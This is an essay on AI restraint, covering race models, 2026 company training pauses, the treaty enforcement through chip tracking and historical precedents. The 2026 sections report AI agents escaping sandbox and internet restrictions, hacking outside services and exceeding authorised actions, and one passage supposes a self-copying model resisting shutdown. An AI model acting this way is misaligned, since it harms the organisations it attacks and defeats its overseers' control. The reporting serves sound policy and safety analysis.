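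Patell and Guest conclude that reassuring a rival is very hard if it is sure that America will gain overwhelming power, but more feasible if it is unsure. An unsure rival may need only a little more confidence to decide against an attack. A promise to slow down has an advantage over the promise they study, because a rival can check it continually and speed up again if the other side cheats. Slowing down also means giving up progress that a country making the promise insincerely would want to keep, so a slowdown that outsiders can see is itself evidence of sincerity.

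### What the models leave out

The RAND model assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards, which is doubtful for AI. Suppose in the invented example one government puts the danger at 20 percent and the other at 2 percent. The less worried government races whatever its rival does. The more worried one can see this, so it races too, despite its better understanding of the danger. A campaign that convinces only one government may therefore achieve little.

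Most of these models also have only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain. Most also fix the value of winning in advance, although it could change during the race. A country that copies the leader cheaply may do better than the leader, which would weaken the reason to race. Abraham and colleagues also point out that hasty development could cause small accidents, and that a public backlash could then stall the country responsible. In the invented example at 5 percent risk, if the prospect of a backlash cut the prize for racing alone from 100 to 70, a government that expected its rival to hold back would hold back too. Voters can have this effect before any accident happens, as long as leaders expect them to react to one.

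Finally, a country contains many players with different payoffs. Roussel and colleagues give the example of American presidential elections every four years, which can push the party in power towards short-term decisions that conflict with the country's long-term interest. A chief executive may similarly lose their job for slowing down, even if shareholders would benefit from every company slowing.

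## Whether companies and states have held back in practice

In most of the models, a company won't hold back for long unless it expects its rivals to do the same. AI companies faced a public test of this in March 2023. About a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. Bengio, Musk and thousands of others signed the letter.

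None of the leading companies paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, and released it in December. Anthropic released a new model in July, and Musk announced xAI the same month, less than four months after signing the letter that called for a pause. Altman said that spring that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but he said it to correct a claim in an early version of the letter, not to agree to its request.

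The letter asked for a lot, since every company would have had to stop for six months, with no agreed way to check on the others, over dangers that no AI system had yet demonstrated. Its failure shows that companies ignored a warning about a future danger, but it doesn't show how they would behave after an accident.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Later in 2023 Anthropic promised to pause on its own if its models became too powerful for its safety measures. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By June Anthropic had also offered to slow down if every rival did. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog essay, calls this offer "a pledge that never has to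 be kept".

Anthropic made the promise when the danger seemed distant and dropped it when keeping it might have meant falling behind, as someone who thinks competition determines the course of AI development would expect. But the company's written policy turned out to be a poor guide to its conduct. It then stopped some of its work in August and delayed a new model in November, although no rule required it to do either.

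### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In the July accident, OpenAI's agents hacked four other services besides Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI did not name the four services. It discovered the attack on 20 July and shut the agents down.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately halted research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

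OpenAI says the new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Still, OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, less than three weeks after it announced the pause. It had said in August that Astra might have reached the company's highest danger level for hacking ability.

### The September pause and the model OpenAI held back

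On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training. It did far less than the earlier agent, sending some questions to a public chatbot to try to finish a search task. But OpenAI had announced stronger controls only a month before, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that they were insufficient.

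The company responded more broadly than it had in July. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, stopped using them with tools, and decided never to resume training the model involved. But it fell short of its own rules during the incident. In August OpenAI had said that it expected staff to pause any activity that triggered a top-priority alert unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. In September they stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically, and when it didn't, staff were unsure whether they were supposed to stop it.

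OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access and plans to keep this restriction until it considers its safeguards adequate, according to the company's explanation quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Outsiders can confirm only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, themselves found several weaknesses in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier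 AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026).

OpenAI also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do during internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited it as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time. A company gives up more by withholding a model nearly ready to sell than by stopping training for 11 days. But OpenAI would have had some commercial reason to wait anyway, because businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

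### Anthropic's halts and its delayed model

Anthropic had accidents too. On 30 July it announced that its model Claude had hacked three organisations during tests, which staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company then halted hacking evaluations run by outside firms and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

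The delay Amodei announced on 30 November was different because, by his account, no incident caused it. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, from November to January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. It is using the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, from theft. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei admits they will make up for some of the delay.

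*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial." He says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a few months means three, six weeks is nearly half the gap between American rivals. It is also roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese models.

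Other figures make the delay look smaller. UNN reports that a METR study found Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If a company working at double speed stopped completely for six weeks, it would be back on the schedule it would have kept without AI six weeks after restarting.

*Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether outsiders can tell if the delay happened, since only Anthropic knew the original date and only it will decide when the work is good enough. But the essay also supplies the best evidence that the delay is real. In October, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, and a company can be punished for lying in a prospectus. Anthropic also warned investors there that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors.

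Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public for now. Amodei says holding models back has led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had already kept its Mythos model from general release from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result, *Same Song, New Ticker* reports. If he is right, the Mythos delay is the clearest case of a company giving up some of its lead for safety. But his estimate is the only evidence of that loss, and he has an interest in showing that Anthropic makes sacrifices.

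### Whether rivals followed

Rivals rarely stopped because another company had stopped. Anthropic's August halts came soon after OpenAI's, but Anthropic was dealing with break-ins by its own models. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began, and updated its best models in November while OpenAI was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. When Amodei announced his own delay, Altman and Greg Brockman replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans. UA.News reports no matching delay.

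According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He implied, however, that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

Internet access is a partial exception. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that the safety benefits of disconnecting AI data centres would justify the burden for a company acting alone. He thought research teams would practically have to move into the data centres. In October both leading companies imposed restrictions anyway. Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access about two weeks before OpenAI announced its rule, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI avoided much of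 the burden by giving its models a large stored copy of the web to search. Nobody has shown that one company copied the other, but each could restrict its models without worrying that its main rival would gain much by keeping its own models online.

No company clearly lost its place among the leaders because of these pauses. Anthropic's share price rose on the day it announced the November delay, but this is only weak evidence that the delay did the company little harm. A widely used stock index was adding the company at the close of trading, so some funds had to buy its shares whatever they thought of the delay.

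### Concrete danger, or a low price

The record of 2026 supports two different readings. The first is that companies hold back once a danger becomes concrete. They ignored the 2023 letter, but three years later OpenAI stopped work within days of a real break-in. It also took less to make them stop as the year went on. In July OpenAI paused after its agents attacked other companies, in September it paused after an agent questioned a chatbot, and in November Anthropic delayed a model without any incident.

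Some changes outlasted the pauses. OpenAI still accepts the burden of monitoring and of training without the internet. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI says its new requirements slow down its releases. Over several years, a permanent requirement like this could delay AI more than an 11-day pause.

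On the other reading, this restraint has been brief, has followed accidents, and has required little sacrifice. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, and the first was only partial. Even counting Anthropic's planned six weeks, no company has come close to the six-month training pause that the 2023 letter requested. The companies chose what to stop and when to restart, and they kept selling their existing products. Much of the work they did during the pauses was also in their own interest. A company whose agents break into other businesses has to fix its security anyway, and protecting its model weights from theft protects its most valuable asset.

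The second reading fits the training pauses better but doesn't explain everything. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra while its main rival keeps releasing models, and Anthropic held Mythos back for months. So competition leaves companies some choice, and they have accepted delays of weeks, and sometimes months, for reasons that include safety. But nobody yet knows whether a company would keep holding back while a rival overtook it, because that hasn't clearly happened. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents Anthropic's new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

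### What made the companies stop

Accidents are the best-supported explanation for this restraint. The Hugging Face breach probably started OpenAI's August pause, and worry about Astra may have lengthened it. OpenAI began halting work right after the breach and concluded only on 7 August that Astra might have critical abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the August measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, and the company's own account also cites early evidence of Astra's hacking ability. In September, the accident was the only trigger OpenAI gave.

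Employees' influence is harder to trace. KTVU attributes the halt of GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers but gives no details. If KTVU is right, this is the one case where staff clearly changed a decision. The employees' letter on pacing came out on 28 July, eight days after OpenAI discovered the attack, so it can't be why the company first stopped work. The letter may have made later pauses easier for executives to defend.

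No regulator is known to have ordered any of these pauses. Executives may still have hoped to avoid stricter laws by acting first, but companies rarely admit to such motives, and the timing of the pauses can't reveal them.

The break-ins and the industry's own warnings made AI safety a mainstream subject during 2026, so it is hard to separate the effect of public alarm from that of the accidents that caused it. Google's response to a similar accident allows a rough comparison. Its Gemini AI hacked three companies in May during a test of its hacking abilities, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Google does not appear to have paused training in the meantime. By contrast, Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, and OpenAI admitted responsibility and paused within weeks. Publicity may explain the difference, but the attack on Hugging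 Face was also far more serious. Hundreds of agents took part in it, whereas Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found them in public files in the other two.

People with little technical understanding called for one sensible precaution before OpenAI took it. In September an anonymous security engineer at the company complained that nearly every post he wrote drew five to ten comments telling him to just disconnect the models from the internet. He thought this showed how little people understood about how laboratories work. A month later OpenAI announced that it was training its frontier models without internet access. The comments probably didn't change the company's mind, since its stated reasons were technical and its own agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected its test environments to the outside world.

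### What the governments have agreed

Governments have done less to hold back than companies have. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's term for AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and its main provisions concern how companies supervise themselves, so a company could satisfy all three while building AI faster.

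After a summit in September, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to create a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Such a channel could still be useful. If an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would need to find out quickly whether the American government had ordered the attack.

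Trump and Xi went a little further in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". But no written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese government's news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

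Even as Bessent describes it, the understanding limits how armies use AI, not how capable it becomes. Nobody has said publicly what counts as a major action or how either side would check that the other was complying. Both armies also have reasons to test the limits. China's army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its enemies, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. In September the Pentagon announced a new command to expand its use of AI and drones.

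Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow development. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that when Bessent was asked how the United States could cooperate with China and still win the race, he said the two had nothing to do with each other and added, "We must stay ahead." Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he ruled out any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. China's position on speed is less explicit. Its commerce ministry condemned Amodei's plan, and Xi's reported remarks in Shenzhen were about security and human control, not the pace of development.

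Governments, too, may hold back once a danger becomes concrete. No AI accident has yet hurt either country as directly as the Hugging Face breach hurt OpenAI's reputation. Liao expects AI mistakes to kill people repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wants governments to work out beforehand how such an error could start or prolong a war, because they might not be able to contain a military accident the way OpenAI contained its agents.

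## Whether governments still have the means to enforce restraint

A catastrophic AI error might persuade governments to hold back, but they would then have to make companies and other countries comply. The American government has already used some of its power over AI companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

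That order covered the use of two finished models from one American company. To change the course of development, governments would have to control training in every country capable of it.

### Why chips make control possible

Ideas and software cross borders easily, but frontier training also needs thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to make and hard to hide in large numbers. Researchers measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes, and needs large cooling equipment.

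Very few companies can produce these chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Koopmanschap and Barten add in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count nearly every new AI chip.

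Most chips also go to a few countries and companies. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large clusters gave China 15 percent, but it used a different method, so the lower figure doesn't prove that China's share has shrunk. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

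These shares don't show who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many systems are available remotely, so a company in one country can train a model on chips in another. A limit would have to cover rented chips too.

### How a limit would work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 operations. Developers would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Smaller runs would not need permission.

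The upper limit is a tenth of the figure in the Sanders and Casar bill and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training only above 10^25 or 10^27 operations, so the published limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand.

Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, and place it in a facility open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long a cluster of that size would take to break the rules. Running continuously, it would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving registered chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor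 would have to stop making AI chips.

Inside the data centres, inspectors would use cameras, measure power consumption and network traffic, and rerun some declared jobs to check the declarations. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. People could otherwise keep using existing AI products.

The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because better methods would undermine a limit on computation. Counting chips can't reveal that kind of research, so to enforce the restriction, governments would protect whistleblowers and interview researchers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, which makes this more practical than it sounds.

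Members would not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a country that refused to join, and they could stop renting chips to it. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other measures to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. National laws would presumably set the penalties for individuals, such as the prison terms in the American bill.

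These measures could work well against a small country that depends on foreign chips, but they would be much weaker against the United States or China, each of which would have a veto on the treaty's governing council. The main restraint on each of those two would be the prospect that the other would discover a violation and start racing again, so the treaty needs inspections that both trust.

### Which parts exist today

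Inspectors could start visiting data centres and chip factories now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers remote video inspection relatively established, but describes as novel any audit of the computing capacity that cloud companies supply to customers. It suggests using export controls to test such methods before a broader AI agreement depends on them.

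Chips that could securely report their own activity, even if a government tried to tamper with them, are further off. Scher and colleagues expect them to take two to five years to develop, plus time to manufacture them or modify old chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding the need for such chips by monitoring the data passing between a whole cluster and the outside world. This would produce evidence of what declared chips are doing, but it wouldn't find undeclared ones.

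The hardest part of enforcing restraint is finding the data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searched satellite images for them. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. If a government deliberately hid its chips, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection.

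A total of 10,000 chips is far above the treaty's limit of 16. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach the prohibited 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, and 1,000 would do it in 12 days. A hidden site with 1,000 would still need more than three years to reach 10^26. Inspectors can therefore be fairly confident of catching the largest projects, but to catch small ones they would have to rely on sales records, informants and the honesty of local police.

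Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Tracing purchases also helps. Researchers have linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think they could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

### How governments could lose the option

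In August 2026, Peter Barnett, one of the researchers who drafted the treaty, argued in *The Closing Window* that several trends could make this kind of enforcement much harder or effectively impossible by the time governments might want it. He is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, so he has a reason to stress urgency, but readers can check the trends separately.

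Chips are spreading, and Barnett worries more about the number of untracked chips than their share of the total, because a large enough hidden stock could support a dangerous training run. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Part of the evidence is that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Governments might also stockpile chips before a treaty took effect, or refuse to open military data centres to inspectors.

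Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If smugglers keep diverting the same fraction of new chips, the amount of hidden computing power grows just as fast.

Developers could also split a training run among many small sites. Two hundred clusters of 16 H100s, each too small to need registering, could together perform 10^26 operations in a year if slow connections did not reduce their output. The chips would cost about $100 million. Barnett's evidence is that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods for distributed training, but this does not show that anyone can train a frontier model this way. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, lowering the 16-chip limit or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but each of these would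 make enforcement more intrusive.

### How a fixed threshold loses force

Better training methods may weaken a treaty more than hidden chips. Scher and colleagues use the historical estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a factor of three to a factor of sixty.

Suppose training an AI able to design a dangerous pathogen takes 10^27 operations today, and governments prohibit any training run above 10^25, a hundredth of that. If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, it drops to about 3.3 × 10^26 after one year, 1.1 × 10^26 after two and 1.2 × 10^25 after four. Soon after that, a developer can legally train the same dangerous system. A few years later, 16 unregistered H100s can do it in a year.

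| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until the system fits under the limit | Time until 16 H100s could train it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 6.9 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 3.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |

If the number of chips a project needs falls threefold each year, a project that needs 100,000 today would need about 3,700 in three years, fewer than satellites can reliably find. To keep the original margin, governments would have to cut the limit by a factor of 27 over those three years and search for ever smaller sites.

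The draft treaty lets its technical director change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but either the United States or China could veto the change after 30 days. Governments would be negotiating over thresholds that need to keep changing, without knowing how fast. A single discovery can also upset any schedule for changing them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

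This is why they want to restrict research as well as chips. If the restrictions on research worked, the requirement would fall more slowly than in the table. But they would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a researcher can have a useful idea without buying anything.

### When AI does the research, or the model already exists

Interviewing researchers would achieve little if AI systems did the research. Companies are already trying to automate it, as the employees acknowledged in their letter on pacing. An automated researcher could also look for training methods that need less computing power while running on chips that the treaty allows for ordinary use. Barnett therefore counts a model that can substantially automate AI research as dangerous even if it can't directly harm anyone.

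Once a dangerous model exists, controlling training isn't enough. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. The leading openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers make many copies during ordinary training. A company could delete every copy and still be unable to prove to a rival government that it had. If the company published the model or a thief stole it, governments would have to police every small cluster that could run it.

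An autonomous model that could copy itself between computers and resist shutdown would be harder still to contain. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the global internet or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even those measures might fail, since some data centres are shielded.

### Economic dependence and political will

Restraint could also come to require sacrifices that voters won't accept. People may come to rely on AI at work, for medical advances or for companionship, and investors are already building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. AI companies lobby against restrictions and may use their own systems to persuade the public. Barnett mentions a documented case in which an AI company apparently funded a site of AI-generated news aimed at discrediting its critics.

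The evidence here is weaker, because much of it concerns what people may do in the future. People can also depend on existing products without supporting the development of more powerful ones. Under the draft treaty, businesses could keep the systems they already use, which would greatly reduce the cost of stopping further development. Barnett also accepts that job losses or misuse could turn the public against AI.

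Enforcement also depends on relations between countries. A war between the United States and China could end any chance of mutual inspection, and if AI development spread to more countries, there would be more governments to persuade. Barnett thinks enforcement might in extreme cases require military force, which leaders may be unwilling to threaten. He expects they would be more willing if they feared AI enough to stop their own projects.

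### What would keep the option open

Barnett recommends measures well short of a halt. Governments would find out where AI chips are, fight smuggling and require new chips to report their location securely before they work. They would encourage small customers to rent chips in large data centres instead of buying them, restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, and fund monitoring technology that can withstand attack by a state.

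He wants AI companies to report their models' capabilities, any accidents and how many chips they hold. He also wants legal protection for whistleblowers and perhaps permanent inspectors on site. The American and Chinese governments could begin by telling each other where their major data centres are.

Barnett says the costs would be relatively small, which seems fair compared with a halt, but some of these measures have serious drawbacks. Keeping chips in a few large data centres strengthens the companies that own the centres. Denying China chipmaking equipment gives it a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, which Barnett wants to avoid.

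### How long the physical bottlenecks may last

Chip manufacturing gives some reason to doubt that governments are quickly losing the means to enforce restraint. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, and Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years. A secret factory for frontier AI chips isn't feasible today. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

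If the world's computing power keeps growing about 2.5 times a year, the chips that exist today will also matter less, making up only 16 percent of the total in two years. A government that began tracking every new chip now would soon be tracking most computing power, even if it never found the smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues reply that a dangerous training run needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's supply they make up. But AI chips typically last only a few years, so a hidden stock that nobody could replenish would eventually wear out.

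Physical limits may also slow frontier AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their computing power faster than the world's total has grown, partly by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI argues that once the top companies have most of that supply, their growth will depend more on total chip production.

All this is good evidence that governments could limit the largest training runs for some years. It is much weaker evidence that they could keep a particular ability out of reach, because more efficient training methods help everyone who follows the leaders. If only the very largest runs produce dangerous systems, the bottlenecks give governments a lot of time. But if next year's frontier models are already dangerous, controlling chip factories won't prevent others from matching them a few years later with far fewer chips.

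### If public support comes late

Barnett thinks nobody will be able to recognise the point of no return in advance. Researchers don't know how many hidden chips are too many, and before training a model they don't know what it will be able to do. It is therefore risky to wait for strong public demand before preparing to enforce anything. If a treaty took five years to negotiate while the computation needed to build a given system fell threefold a year, a system that only the largest companies could build at the start would need 243 times less computation by the end.

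Public support would still help if it came late. Barnett thinks several obstacles can be reversed, including the influence of AI companies, governments' refusal to admit inspectors and their reluctance to punish violations. Voters could help change all of these. But he thinks better training methods and the existence of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse, however strongly the public objected.

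The accidents of 2026 suggest that a concrete danger prompts action sooner than a predicted one. But an accident alarming enough to create support for a ban might involve a model that someone had already copied. Governments could register chips and develop inspection methods before such an accident. These measures would need much less public support than a ban because they wouldn't take AI away from anyone who uses it. Voters would still have to understand why a chip register matters, though, and a general fear of AI might not lead them to ask for one.

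## What past restraint on technology shows

Scientists and governments have sometimes held back a dangerous technology without public demand. Usually a small group decided, and most citizens heard about it afterwards, if at all. The implications of each case for AI depend on how much the group gave up, how badly its rivals wanted the same thing, and whether anyone could detect cheating.

### Recombinant DNA

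In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that she planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her teacher, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria could escape and spread a cancer-causing gene among people. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Pollack urged her supervisor, the biochemist Paul Berg, to stop the work at once. Mertz gave up the experiment. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he shelved it too after talking to colleagues.

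By 1973 new methods had made it much easier to join DNA from different species, and the worry spread. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter asking scientists not to start two kinds of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. According to *Trust in Science*, a later article on gene editing, one kind would have given bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself.

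The moratorium had no inspectors or penalties, but Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that all scientists kept to it, including some who disagreed with it. It lasted about seven months, until scientists from around the world met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and replaced it with rules.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk. At the lowest level, people had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they needed air locks, showers on the way out, and bacteria bred to grow only in the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

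The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, then made the rules a condition of its grants. Companies didn't depend on that money, but Grace finds that they followed the rules more rigorously than most universities did. The companies had more to spend on safety and strong incentives to comply. Yi is more skeptical about compliance, noting that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules during the race to clone the insulin gene. The NIH relaxed the rules over the years as the organisms turned out to be far less dangerous than people had feared.

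The scientists at Asilomar postponed some experiments for months, and a few for longer, but they never gave up the technology. Some of them already knew it could be worth a lot of money. A Stanford student had proposed in 1969 that engineered bacteria could manufacture human hormones, and Stanford applied for a patent on the basic methods in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force, but no company was yet selling a product. Berg believes that when Congress later took an interest in tighter control, the prospect of commercial use made people lose interest in a ban. AI companies already sell products worth tens of billions of dollars a year, so if Berg is right, the easiest time for similar restraint on AI has passed.

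The scientists also had mixed motives. Many wanted to write their own rules before Congress did, and on the last night a law professor frightened them with a talk about who would be liable if anyone got hurt. Grace doubts that the same group would have shut down much of their field over a danger that looked greater but was still unproven. Pollack told her that he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had affected his own work.

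### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. The United States had been developing them since the Second World War and had a working arsenal. Accidents and the war in Vietnam had drawn some public attention to chemical and biological weapons, but Nixon acted on an internal government review.

Nixon's advisers didn't think the biological arsenal was worth much. Germ weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the army that releases them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American research might also have shown poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In the game models, this means holding back was the better choice for the United States whatever the Soviet Union did.

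The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons, and 188 states now belong to it (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). It has no verification system, partly because biological weapons programmes are so hard to identify.

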